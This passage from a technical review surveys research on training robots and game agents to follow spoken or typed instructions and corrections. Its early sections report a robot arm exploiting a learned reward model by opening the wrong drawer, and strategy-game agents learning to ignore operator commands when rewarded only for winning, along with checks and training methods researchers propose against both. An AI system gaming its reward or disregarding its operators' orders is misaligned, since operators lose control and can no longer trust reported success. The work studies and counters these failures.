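These specialised models can be good enough to train a real robot. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that practice with such a model raised a real arm's success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. But a robot can succeed more often and still exploit the reward model. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often it opened the upper one instead. Before this training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

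| Reward used in training | Change in success, in percentage points | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) anticipated this kind of mistake when they developed Robometer, another specialised model. They trained it partly on recordings paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct score was zero. Even so, it gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, almost the same as the 0.64 for successes, while the average over all runs was 0.32.

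Luo and colleagues show why successes and wrong-drawer failures then both become more common. If training maximises reward while keeping the policy close to where it started, the best policy multiplies the frequency of each kind of run by exp(r / β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. If β is 0.5 and every run earns the average score of its group, which works out at about 0.18 for the remaining failures, successes rise from 17% to about 30% of runs and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%. The measured results were 27% and 25%. Wrong-drawer runs can become more common even if they score lower than successful runs, as long as they score higher than the failed attempts that make up most of the robot's early behavior.

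The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. After training with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

The closest test of the Illinois formula used LIV, a pretrained network whose reward is also the similarity between an image and an instruction. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a blue one. Over four training runs, the similarity score rose while successes fell from 81 to 16 out of 256 tests, and stacks of the blue cube rose from 72 to 177. Rewarding true task completion instead produced 226 successes and lowered the similarity score. The Illinois network might be better at telling such instructions apart because it learns from the robot's own surroundings and from direct contrasts between the intents on its list, but nobody seems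 to have given it this test.

Luo and colleagues propose running the untrained policy only 120 to 512 times, labelling what happened, and checking whether wrong-object runs score higher on average than the runs they could replace. This test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. For the household robot, the test would mean checking how well a lit television scores after a request for the lamp.

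If the check finds a problem, a simulator can help fix it. After each run, the software puts every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started, redraws the images and scores those instead, so an open upper drawer earns no reward. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the real arm, down from 24.2%, and succeeded about as often as before. A robot that practises in someone's living room can't redraw its images this way, so its owner would have to rely on the check and watch the recordings.

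## Game agents that must follow commands as well as win

Agents in strategy games are rewarded for winning, and an operator's order can make winning less likely, so they may learn to ignore it. A household robot rewarded for carrying out commands doesn't face this conflict. People typed the commands for the game agents below, or software generated them, so speech recognition was not involved. But an agent that has learned to ignore typed orders would ignore spoken ones too.

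Xu, Wang and Wu studied this conflict in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains army units and tries to destroy the enemy's units or base. The unit types beat one another roughly as in rock-paper-scissors. Xu and colleagues wanted an agent that wins often but also obeys orders, even poor ones. If only a few enemies are left and the commander says "retreat", the agent should retreat.

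### Why a reward for winning weakens obedience

According to the supplement to *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent receives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. This reward doesn't depend on the command. So unless a command tells the agent something it can't see for itself, the action most likely to win is the same whatever the command is. A policy π(a | s, c) that responds to the command c can therefore do no better than one that ignores it, and it will do worse whenever the command is bad.

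Xu and colleagues saw this happen when they gave the agent random commands during reinforcement learning. It ended up winning about as often with random commands as with none. Commands from a model of human commanders had the same effect.

Imitation learning keeps the link between orders and actions, but it copies the players' mistakes. The MiniRTS recordings come from pairs of people, one typing orders and the other controlling the units. They contain 63,285 commands, or 13.7 per game on average. The pairs won only 47.2% of their games, against weaker opponents than the one the agents later faced. In one example, the commander ordered an attack and the other player attacked an undamaged enemy instead of one that was nearly dead.

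### How much reward obedience needs

Suppose that obeying an order gives the agent a 40% chance of winning and ignoring it gives 60%. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected rewards are

obey: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

ignore: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

The agent does better by ignoring the order. To reverse the choice, the designer has to add a bonus for obedience of more than 0.4, which is twice the difference between the two chances of winning. (If a loss counted as 0 instead of −1, anything above 0.2 would be enough.)

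A bonus of 0.5 would be enough to make the agent obey in this case, but not in every case. If the agent is about to win and the commander orders a retreat, ignoring the order might give a 95% chance of winning and obeying it only 10%, so the bonus would have to exceed 1.7. A bonus above 2 always works, because the result of the game can't change the reward by more than 2. The agent can still play well within its orders. Every way of obeying "attack" earns the same bonus, so the agent still expects the most reward from attacking the nearly dead enemy.

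Software has to recognise obedience in order to reward it, which is difficult. Suppose a checker gives the bonus to 90% of obedient runs but also, by mistake, to 30% of disobedient ones. Obeying then raises the expected bonus by only 0.6 times the full bonus, so the bonus needed in the first example rises from 0.4 to 0.67. If the checker can't tell the two kinds of run apart, no bonus is large enough. A bonus for each command would also encourage long games with many commands, much as repeated praise encouraged the corridor robot to go back and forth.

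A checker is easy to write for "build an archer" but hard to write for "defend". Xu and colleagues tried learning a reward for obedience from the human games, but the resulting agent won only 57.3% of its games even with helpful commands, and it largely ignored bad ones. Their own method uses no bonus for obedience.

### Alternating between winning and copying

The method, called RED, searches for the policy that wins most often among those that stay close to what people did when given the same commands. Xu and colleagues measured closeness with the usual imitation loss on human games and allowed this loss to be at most 10% higher than that of an agent that only copies people.

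1. The agent learns to copy the human games. Reinforcement learning from scratch failed completely.
2. It then plays against the computer and learns from wins and losses with PPO. During this phase it receives no commands, so it never earns reward for disobeying one.
3. Next it returns to imitation, using the human games and an equal amount of play from its own victories.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 40 rounds.

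The agent could exploit a loophole by learning to play well when it has no command and to copy people's weak play when it has one. To see whether this happened, Xu and colleagues built an agent that behaves this way, called Switch, from two separate policies. They also tested an agent trained only to win after the initial imitation, and one called Joint, which was trained to win and imitate at the same time.

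The table gives the percentage of games won. The helpful commander was a program that knew the enemy's unit type, ordered units that beat it, and then let the agent play alone. The harmful commander ordered the units that would do worst.

| Commands | Trained to win | Switch | Joint | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 57.5 | 51.8 | 57.8 |
| Helpful | 89.3 | 78.7 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| Random | 53.3 | 12.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
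| From a model of human commanders | 43.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Harmful | 15.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

RED did better than Switch with every kind of command, so some of what it learned without commands carried over to playing with them. Its actions differed most from the human players' after commands to attack or defend, which leave many details open, and mostly matched them after "mine" or "stop".

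The trade-off between obedience and winning is easier to see in Joint, which has a weight that sets how much imitation counts. Raising this weight from 0.5 to 2 lowered the win rate under random commands from 34.3% to 28.9%, which suggests more obedience, but it also lowered the win rate without commands from 54.9% to 48.4%. Alternating the two kinds of training avoided most of this loss. However, Joint reached 57.7% without commands when the researchers adjusted the weight during training, so careful tuning can achieve much of the same benefit. RED reached 61.2% with a similar adjustment.

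### Losing as evidence of obedience

Xu and colleagues sensibly reason that an obedient agent should lose more often when its orders are bad, but an agent can also lose because a strange command confuses it. When they replaced every word of the helpful commands with a marker for unknown words, leaving nothing to obey, RED won 24.7% of its games, fewer than with random commands. The harmful commander gives better evidence of obedience, since it cut RED's win rate to 0.9%, far below its win rate with meaningless commands.

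Rewarding the agent only for winning weakened its obedience but did not remove it. Helpful commands still raised its win rate from 57.5% to 89.3%, and harmful ones lowered it to 15.9%. In a direct test at the start of a game, it built the type of unit it was told to build in 82% to 99% of attempts, depending on the type, compared with 89% to 99% for RED. Xu and colleagues think the agent kept some obedience from its initial imitation training and that orders are harder to follow later in a game.

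The result of such a test also depends on which command is given. The agent with the learned obedience reward built spearmen in 82.6% of attempts when told to, but dragons in only 1.8%. Changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed reveals such differences.

For anyone planning to add a microphone, the most useful experiment is one in which the researchers damaged the helpful commands.

| Change to the commands | RED's win rate | Word error rate this corresponds to |
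|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0% |
| Random words added, doubling the length | 81.1% | 100% |
| Half the words deleted | 61.1% | 50% |
| Half the words replaced at random | 56.7% | 50% |

Adding words to the commands produced the highest word error rate but did the least harm. With half the words replaced, the agent did no better than with no commands.

### What the students thought

Xu and colleagues tested the agents' obedience with 30 students, who could pick a suggested command or type their own. Each student played with all four agents in shuffled order and ranked them by how well they followed commands. RED had the best average rank, 2.3, followed by Switch at 2.4, Joint at 2.5 and the agent trained only to win at 2.8.

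These differences are small. An agent ranked at random would average 2.5, and if 30 students ranked the agents at random, two particular agents would differ by at least half a place about 13% of the time. All four agents also received almost the same number of first-place votes. Xu and colleagues suspect that students favoured whichever agent they encountered first, because they spent a long time with it while learning the game, and recommend a separate practice stage for future studies.

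Each student then played two games with each agent and tried to win, which gave 60 games per agent. RED won clearly more often than Switch and Joint, and about as often as the agent trained only to win. These results don't show how much the students' commands contributed to the wins, though, since an agent may win more often by ignoring a poor commander.

One student's game shows why a commander might want an agent that obeys even when it estimates that a command will hurt its chances of winning. Dragons are expensive, so a player who builds them early usually loses to the enemy's first attacks, and agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to build cheaper units. The student noticed that the computer opponent always attacks early, and ordered several guard towers before asking for dragons. The towers held off the attacks, and when the student typed "scout the map", the dragons found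 and destroyed the enemy. RED carried out the plan and filled in details, such as placing the towers close together. Krening and Feigh argued for binding advice because of the operator's preferences, but here the operator also had a better plan.

### SIMA 2, an agent whose reward depends on the instruction

The conflict largely disappears if the instruction defines what counts as success. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays many commercial video games, learns this way. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model. The agent sees the same screen as a human player, acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse, and can reason in text before acting. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", for example, it worked out that this meant the red house and walked there. Gemini can process audio, but the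 performance tests used written instructions.

Most of SIMA 2's training data comes from people playing games. In some sessions, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so the instructions caused the actions. In others, players described their own actions afterwards, and the descriptions may not match what they had in mind at the time. A smaller set of examples includes reasoning and dialogue written by Gemini, and the agent learned from all of this data by imitation.

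Reinforcement learning came next. Each training task consisted of a saved game state, a written instruction and a program that checked whether the agent had followed it. The agent earned reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about the game world. Some tasks carried extra reward to make the agent better at following instructions and easier to control. An agent that ignores "gather wood" and goes exploring earns no reward, so it doesn't face the choice the MiniRTS agent faced. The SIMA Team compare the agent before and after this stage on tests of coding, mathematics and science, but not on game tasks, so it's unclear how much reinforcement learning improved its obedience.

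The team judged success in three ways. In research environments, software read the true state of the world, such as whether a cube was off the ground. Commercial games seldom give access to this information, so programs checked the screen for evidence of success, such as a message that the player had collected an item. For tasks that no program could easily check, five people independently watched each recording and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

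Some of the automatic checks were strict about whether the agent did what was intended. A message had to stay on the screen for several seconds, which made an agent less likely to pass by briefly opening the right menu. In some tasks, the agent also failed if it kept acting after finishing. These rules help an operator who wants the agent to do what they asked and then stop.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports average success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for its predecessor SIMA 1 and 71% for people. SIMA 2 closed 85% of the gap between SIMA 1 and human players. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), SIMA 1's figure comes from a new set of tests that is much harder than the original.

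The human figure understates what the players could do, because some tasks allowed as little as three seconds and people often ran out of time. They knew the games well and did better without the limit. The agent more often failed because it explored badly, and it was weakest at fighting and gathering resources. Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro only 7.0%, so general knowledge of language and images is far from enough to play.

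SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in two games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories. First-time players also struggled with the games, succeeding on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% in ASKA, a Viking survival game.

The SIMA Team also let the agent practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. At first the agent passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after several rounds of training it passed all of them. But the same kind of model provided both the training reward and the test scores, so a high score could partly reflect behaviour that the model overrates, as happened with robots that opened the wrong drawer. Reassuringly, in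 a separate demonstration where people gave the instructions, an agent that had practised in this way got further in the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

### From fixed sentences to the way people talk

SIMA 2 gets its language ability from Gemini. Earlier agents that learned from computer-generated template sentences handled ordinary phrasing poorly. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a simulated room to follow commands such as "Put a mug on the tray", then tested them on instructions that people had typed without seeing the template. The human instructions used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates. For the mug, people wrote instructions such as "Keep the cup in atub".

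| Agent | Template commands | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned language only from the templates | 99% | 36% |
| Added pretrained BERT | 99% | 43% |
| Added BERT and typing errors during training | 98% | 70% |
| People carrying out the same kind of instructions | not tested | 69% |

An agent that put a random object in a random place would have succeeded 17% of the time. The first agent's near-perfect score on template commands was therefore a poor guide to how well it would serve a real operator. People did no better than the best agent because some instructions were ambiguous or named the wrong object, though the estimate of human performance comes from only five testers.

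Pretraining helps because BERT has already learned from text that "cup" and "mug" are similar. The typing errors used in training gave each letter a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. They also improved the agent's handling of correctly spelled synonyms, which suggests that they helped partly by keeping it from relying too heavily on the exact template. A voice interface confuses words that sound alike, so the equivalent precaution would presumably be to train on real or simulated recognition errors.

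Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, take a related approach to teammates that must react quickly. Their paper appeared in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. A large language model can understand a warning such as "don't turn left; a child just stepped out", but it may take too long to respond. Srikanth and colleagues therefore use a large model only before training, to write many versions of each message a partner might send. A language network turns each version into a long vector, and a second network learns to compress these vectors to two numbers in one game and 32 in the other. A small policy receives these numbers along with its usual observations and learns with PPO.

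In the first game, the agent has to land a spacecraft while avoiding danger zones it can't see, and a scripted partner tells it where they are. In the second, it drives on a motorway, and the partner says which side another vehicle is about to merge from. Although the test messages used wording the agent had not met in training, agents that received messages scored higher on average than those that didn't, with −3.36 against −7.40 in the landing game and 18.17 against 13.98 in the driving game. Both differences were statistically significant, but each was less than half a standard deviation, so individual runs still varied a lot.

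The varied messages probably helped because they trained the compression network on many wordings of the same warning, so it could give a new wording similar numbers. The experiment doesn't prove this, since Srikanth and colleagues did not train a compression network on a single wording per message for comparison. The language network had also already learned, in its own earlier training, to treat many of the phrases as similar.

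The messages gave these agents information they couldn't observe, and acting on it earned more reward, so reinforcement learning strengthened the connection between message and action. In MiniRTS, random orders weakened that connection. But because the scripted partner's messages were always true, the agents had no chance to learn when to ignore one. Srikanth and colleagues plan to add a filter for mistaken or misleading messages.

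## Spoken corrections while a robot is working

The scripted partner in those games never made a mistake, but operators do. They leave out details, say "red" when they mean "green", or use a word the robot never learned, and often nobody notices until the robot is reaching for the wrong object. A person would then say "no, the green one" and expect the listener to carry on from there. To respond this way, a robot has to change course in the middle of a run. Ideally, it also learns from the correction, so that the operator doesn't have to repeat it the next day.

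### Practising with an operator who makes mistakes

Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, argued that robots should meet corrections during training and not only after it. Röder (2026), in *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics*, a doctoral thesis at Hamburg University of Technology, develops the idea. It distinguishes three kinds of misunderstanding:

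- The instruction is ambiguous. The operator says "grasp the cube" when there are two cubes on the table.
- The instruction misstates the intent. The operator says "the red cube" but means the green one.
- Operator and robot lack common ground. The robot doesn't know a word, for example, or takes a red apple for a tomato.

The experiments took place in a simulator, where a robot arm had to reach, push, grasp or lift one of two or three objects. A program generated the operator's instructions as text from templates, so the experiments did not involve speech recognition. The agent received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images. Its reward was −1 at every step until it completed the task, and 0 once it had.

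When the robot touched a wrong object, the program issued a correction, which the software appended to the original instruction, g. The policy then changed from π(a | s, g) to π(a | s, g + correction), where the plus sign joins the two texts.

The agent may need both the original instruction and the correction to identify the right object. Suppose the operator wants the green cube from a table that holds a green cube, a red cube and a green cuboid. "Grasp the cube" fits both cubes, and the correction "actually, the green one" fits both green objects. Together they identify the green cube. But when the operator corrects a slip of the tongue, as in "pick up the red object, sorry, the blue object", the later words have to override the earlier ones. The agent has no rule for telling these cases apart and must learn the difference from the reward.

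The simulator represents missing common ground less convincingly. When the robot touches the wrong object, the program either repeats the description ("no, the green cube") or rules out that object ("not the green cuboid"). Röder argues that all such mismatches lead to similar outcomes, so one simulation can cover them. But the corrections use words from the agent's training, so the experiments don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar word.

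### Learning from a description of what went wrong

Corrections make the return harder to predict because the agent's current goal may change. Röder therefore used a learning algorithm that estimates returns with two networks and randomly switches off 1% of their units. The amount of variation in their estimates indicates how uncertain those estimates are. In test runs, this uncertainty fell sharply after about ten steps, when the correction typically arrived.

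The new algorithm beat its predecessor on every correction task. The largest improvement Röder reports is in pushing, by a factor of up to 8. The predecessor eventually succeeded in about 15% of those runs, so the final improvement could be at most a factor of 6.7, and the larger figure presumably comes from an earlier point in training. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because the new algorithm added a second technique, layer normalisation, which stabilises training in general, and Röder did not test the two separately. *DAIL* (2025) also has the agent estimate a distribution of returns to help it distinguish between language instructions, but includes no tests in real-world scenes.

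Describing failed runs in hindsight brought a further gain of up to a factor of 3, according to Röder. Suppose the instruction is "push the red cube" and the robot pushes the blue one. The run earns −1 at every step, so the agent learns little from it. But the same movements would have been right if the operator had said "push the red cube, no, the blue cube". A separate network generates this missing correction from the run, and the agent then trains on the run as a success under the longer instruction. The network is itself trained on successful runs, where the words are known to match the movements, so it needs some successes to start with, which the improved algorithm supplied.

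Röder compared this method with two others, one that used no hindsight and one that used perfect descriptions from the program that played the operator. That program could describe a run only as a plain instruction, without a correction. The table gives approximate success rates, and its last column shows the better of two networks that describe runs.

| Task | No hindsight | Perfect descriptions, plain instructions only | Agent's own descriptions, including corrections |
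|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, corrections with "not" | 60% | 50% | close to 100% |
| Push | 40% | almost 20% | up to 100% |
| Push, corrections with "not" | 50% | 20% | over 70% |
| Grasp | 15–20% | 15–20% | 15–20% |

Half of the runs involved no misunderstanding, so an agent that ignored every correction could still succeed in 50% of all runs. In the reaching task, the agent with perfect descriptions stalled at exactly that level, apparently because it had learned to follow instructions but not corrections. An agent with an overall success rate of 70% must have succeeded in at least 40% of the runs with a correction, since 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

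Hindsight helped only where the agent could already control the arm reasonably well. It made little difference in grasping and lifting, and with a wider range of colours, even the best agent on the reaching task succeeded in only about 30% of runs. The program simulating the operator also detected every wrong touch and always had a clear goal, so it was more reliable than most people would be.

### Corrections that a real robot can learn from

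Röder's agents trained for around 100 million steps, with at most 100 steps per run, so each agent needed at least a million runs. Nobody can supervise a real arm through that many runs. Researchers who wanted to correct real robots by voice have mostly turned to imitation learning.

In *Interactive Language*, an early large-scale example from Google, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to push plastic blocks around a table and accept a new instruction at any moment. People first moved the blocks by remote control for hours without labelling anything. Other people then watched the recordings, picked out short stretches and described each as a command, which is hindsight description done by hand. The resulting policy could follow 87,000 different commands with an estimated success rate of 93.5%. A person could guide the arm for several minutes, with instructions like "nudge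 the triangle to the right a bit", until the blocks formed a smiley face. The robot didn't learn from this guidance, so it needed just as much to make another smiley face.

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses spoken corrections as training data. The robot has two policies. Every four seconds, a high-level policy looks at recent camera images and picks a short command such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns that command and the current images into movements of two arms. Both policies learned by copying recorded demonstrations, in which the person controlling the arms said aloud what they were about to do and the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed it.

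Suppose the robot is about to miss the bag with a tape holder. The operator says "stop", then "move a bit to the left". Their words go straight to the low-level policy in place of the high-level command:

action ~ π_low(a | o, operator's words) if the operator has intervened

action ~ π_low(a | o, high-level command) otherwise

The software also stores the operator's words with the images that led up to them, starting two seconds before the intervention because people take time to react. Later it retrains the high-level policy to predict those words from those images. The next time the tape holder is in a similar position, the high-level policy can produce the instruction to move left without the operator. This retraining doesn't change the low-level policy.

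The method uses only imitation learning. The robot receives no reward, and the training doesn't depend on whether a correction worked. Training treats the operator's words as the right answer for that situation, so bad corrections would enter the training data along with good ones. The method resembles the stored action advice described earlier, except that a network decides which new situations are similar enough for the advice to apply.

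If a recording shows a person fumbling a grasp and then recovering, a robot that learns by copying may learn to fumble first. The people making the recordings therefore pressed one foot pedal before a normal instruction and another before a correction, and the software removed the part of the recording that led up to each correction.

### Three jobs for two arms

Shi and colleagues tested the robot on three jobs, with 20 trials for each evaluation. The first was to pack a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, with about 2 mm to spare around the tape holder. The second was to scoop ingredients such as nuts and sweets into a bag to make trail mix. The third was to pick up a plate and wipe gummy bears off it with a sponge. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics.

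Before corrections, the robot never packed all three items. It completed the trail mix in 20% of trials and cleaned the plate in 60%. The table shows how much corrections raised success, in percentage points. Each range covers the stages of a job, such as packing one, two or three items.

| Job | While a person was correcting | After retraining, without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Packing the bag | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
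| Making trail mix | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Cleaning the plate | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

Shi and colleagues summarise the effect of retraining as a 20% higher success rate. They must mean percentage points, since the robot's success rate on the full packing job was zero before retraining. The retrained robot also began to give itself commands such as "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again, and it wiped parts of the plate it had previously missed.

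A person who watches the robot and picks the best command at each moment is close to an ideal high-level policy. With this help, the robot was still far from perfect and only somewhat better than the retrained robot working alone. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level policy, since a better command won't help if the arm can't squeeze a sponge into a bag.

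The low-level policy must also have been trained on the words the operator uses. "Move a bit to the left" worked because the recordings contained many small adjustments with matching descriptions. To collect these, the team watched the robot fail, noted what they wished they could tell it, and recorded the matching movements.

### "That's not trash"

Some corrections don't name a movement. If a robot clearing a table picks up a bowl and the operator says "that's not trash", the robot has to work out that "that" means the bowl in its gripper and that it should put the bowl back. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such remarks, built at the company Physical Intelligence.

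Hi Robot again has two levels, but its high-level policy is a vision-language model with three billion parameters. It receives the camera images, the original request and any later remark, typed or spoken. Software transcribes spoken remarks first, so the system is a cascade. The model then writes a short command for the low-level policy, π0, and can also answer the operator aloud. It chooses a new command every second, or immediately when the operator says something.

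Hi Robot's training data needed user remarks that nobody had made, so the team generated them with a large vision-language model. They first cut recordings of people controlling robots into actions of one to three seconds and labelled each one, for instance "pick up the lettuce". They then asked the model what a user might have said just before that action, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" Röder's describing network also produced language from behaviour, but to supply a reinforcement learner with successes, while Hi Robot's generated remarks became examples to copy. Hi Robot uses no reinforcement learning, and an operator's remark changes only the current job.

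A human evaluator, who didn't know which system was running, scored each trial on two measures. Instruction accuracy is the share of high-level commands that fit both the operator's request and the scene. Task progress is the share of objects that end up where they should be. Comparing the two shows whether a robot chose the wrong actions or carried them out badly. Suppose a table holds four pieces of trash and four dishes, and the operator wants only the trash removed. A robot that always chooses correctly but drops two pieces of trash on the floor scores 100% on instruction accuracy and 75% on task progress. A robot that clears away everything scores 50% on both, if it gets one command per object.

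Hi Robot did better on both measures than two alternatives in table clearing, sandwich making and grocery shopping, with 20 trials per task for each system. One alternative used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model not trained on robot data, to choose commands for the same low-level policy. Hi Robot's instruction accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o often lost track of the scene once the robot started moving, and once issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle". The gap would probably be smaller today, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models interpret images far better.

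The other alternative was π0 alone, which took the operator's words directly as input. This single-level policy did not react to remarks made during a job and tended to continue its usual behavior, such as clearing every object in sight. Its instruction-accuracy score is less reliable than the other systems' scores because it produces no commands to grade, so the evaluator had to guess from its movements what it was attempting.

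Two further comparisons showed that both the separate high-level policy and the invented remarks mattered. The single-level policy still often cleared everything when the team trained it on the invented remarks as well. Without those remarks, the two-level system ignored "this is not trash" and put pickles in a sandwich for someone who had asked for none.

### Finding out which level failed

Hi Robot's low-level policy worked almost flawlessly when an expert typed its commands, but many of the 2024 robot's trials still failed when a person chose the commands. Replacing the high-level policy with a person is a useful test for any robot with two levels. If a job still fails when the person chooses every command, the low-level policy is probably at fault, but if the job now succeeds, the high-level policy had been choosing badly.

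The opposite findings are compatible because the tasks and the low-level policies differed. Getting a tape holder through a bag opening with 2 mm to spare takes more precision than putting a bowl in a bin.

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, found a third place where failures can arise, the range of commands that the low-level policy can follow. Robot recordings usually come with a single broad label, such as "put the carrot in the pot". They used other AI models to label an existing set of recordings with nearly two million commands that were more detailed, then trained a low-level policy by imitation to follow all of them. The policy accepts whole tasks, smaller steps ("reach for the carrot"), plain movements ("move left"), points in the camera image ("grasp at" a pair of coordinates), paths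 for the gripper to follow, and combinations of these.

A person then chose the commands while watching the robot. When they could use any kind of command, the robot succeeded in nearly 100% of trials. It succeeded less often when they could use only one kind, though every kind did better than the task label alone. Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, since the robot could grasp something it couldn't identify by name. Plain movement commands worked best when the task depended on where things were relative to each other, and were the best single kind overall.

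The robot had the same physical skills in every condition, so many of its failures under restricted commands can't have come from a lack of skill. The robot could do what the person wanted, but the permitted commands did not reliably get it to do so. Someone who only saw the robot miss an unfamiliar object might wrongly conclude that it needed more practice at grasping.

The near-perfect score is an upper limit for these tabletop tasks and does not measure what the robot can do by itself, because the person could watch each movement and issue another command after two seconds. Chen and colleagues chose that delay to prevent the person from effectively driving the arm, but a series of commands such as "move left" and "close the gripper" is still fairly close to remote control.

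The person also entered commands on a screen and clicked on the image to specify points. Pixel coordinates are awkward to say aloud, so an operator with only a microphone would lose the kind of command that worked best for unfamiliar objects. A vision-language model could help by turning "the one on the left" into coordinates. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 choose commands in place of the person, though without spoken remarks. Gemini could change its approach when a command failed. In one run, the robot went for the wrong banana after Gemini specified a point, so Gemini switched to a plain movement command to guide the arm towards the right one. On tasks with several steps, the robot got further this way than when Gemini could describe only the next step.

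### Putting a correction into the training objective

The policies in all of these real-robot systems learned by copying. RECAP, the Physical Intelligence method mentioned in the introduction, combines human corrections with reinforcement learning (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*). An expert watches the robot fold laundry, make espresso or assemble boxes, and when it goes wrong, takes over by remote control instead of giving spoken corrections.

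After each run, a person records whether it succeeded. The reward is −1 per step, 0 at the end of a successful run and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. A value network V learns to predict the remaining reward from the camera images and the language command. In a run that is going well, V is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of N steps is then

A = (sum of the N rewards) + V(after) − V(before)

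Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, so V is −100. If the robot works for 10 steps and the network then predicts 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10 steps. If it instead fumbles over those 10 steps and the prediction rises to 105, the advantage is −15.

The software compares each advantage with a threshold for that task and attaches a label, which is literally the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy receives this label as an extra input, I, and learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, by minimising

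−log π(a | o, ℓ) − α·log π(a | I, o, ℓ)

Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the language command, and α sets the weight of the second term. The network learns which actions go with each label. When the robot is working, the software sets the label to "positive" to get the better actions. *ExToken* (2026) classifies this as offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from stored runs. The final step is much like imitation, except that the reward determines the labels.

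The software labels every action from a human correction as positive, whatever the value network predicts. Suppose the expert moves cautiously, and after 10 steps the predicted number of remaining steps has dropped only from 100 to 92. The advantage is −2, so with a threshold of 0 the same movement by the robot would get a negative label, but it gets a positive one because it came from the expert. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. They also acknowledge that interruptions are disruptive, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections can't do much for fine points such as speed. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, and on the robot's practice to refine the rest.

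The results don't show how much the corrections contributed to box assembly, because the team did not train a version without the interventions for comparison. Each of two rounds of training used 600 runs by the robot alone and 360 with interventions, and the number of boxes per hour doubled. For some jobs, practice alone was enough. Two rounds without corrections raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, which it had often failed to do. After two rounds of 600 runs each, also without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

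A spoken correction couldn't directly replace the expert's movements, because "a bit to the left" doesn't specify what each joint should do. Before it acts, though, the policy writes a short description of its next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup". An operator's words could replace that description and later serve as training data for it, as in *Yell At Your Robot*. The robot would still produce the movements itself and might carry out a good correction badly, so it would make sense to have the value network label the movements instead of marking them all as positive.

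The value network would also need to receive the correction. Otherwise, if the operator says "no, the blue cup" while the robot is holding the red one, the robot would get a negative label for putting the red cup down, because that is a step backwards under the original instruction.

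## Robot policies that take raw speech instead of a transcript

Hi Robot and its 2024 predecessor transcribed spoken corrections before the policy received them. A transcript omits the speaker's voice, so "pick up my cup" reads the same whoever says it. Some recent systems give the policy an encoding of the sound instead, which may also save time. The Illinois household robot combined raw sound with reinforcement learning, but the systems below learned by imitation or other supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce the right answers in labelled examples.

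### Speech as typed text

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, describe a wheeled humanoid, built at Carnegie Mellon University for under $15,000, that uses a cascade.

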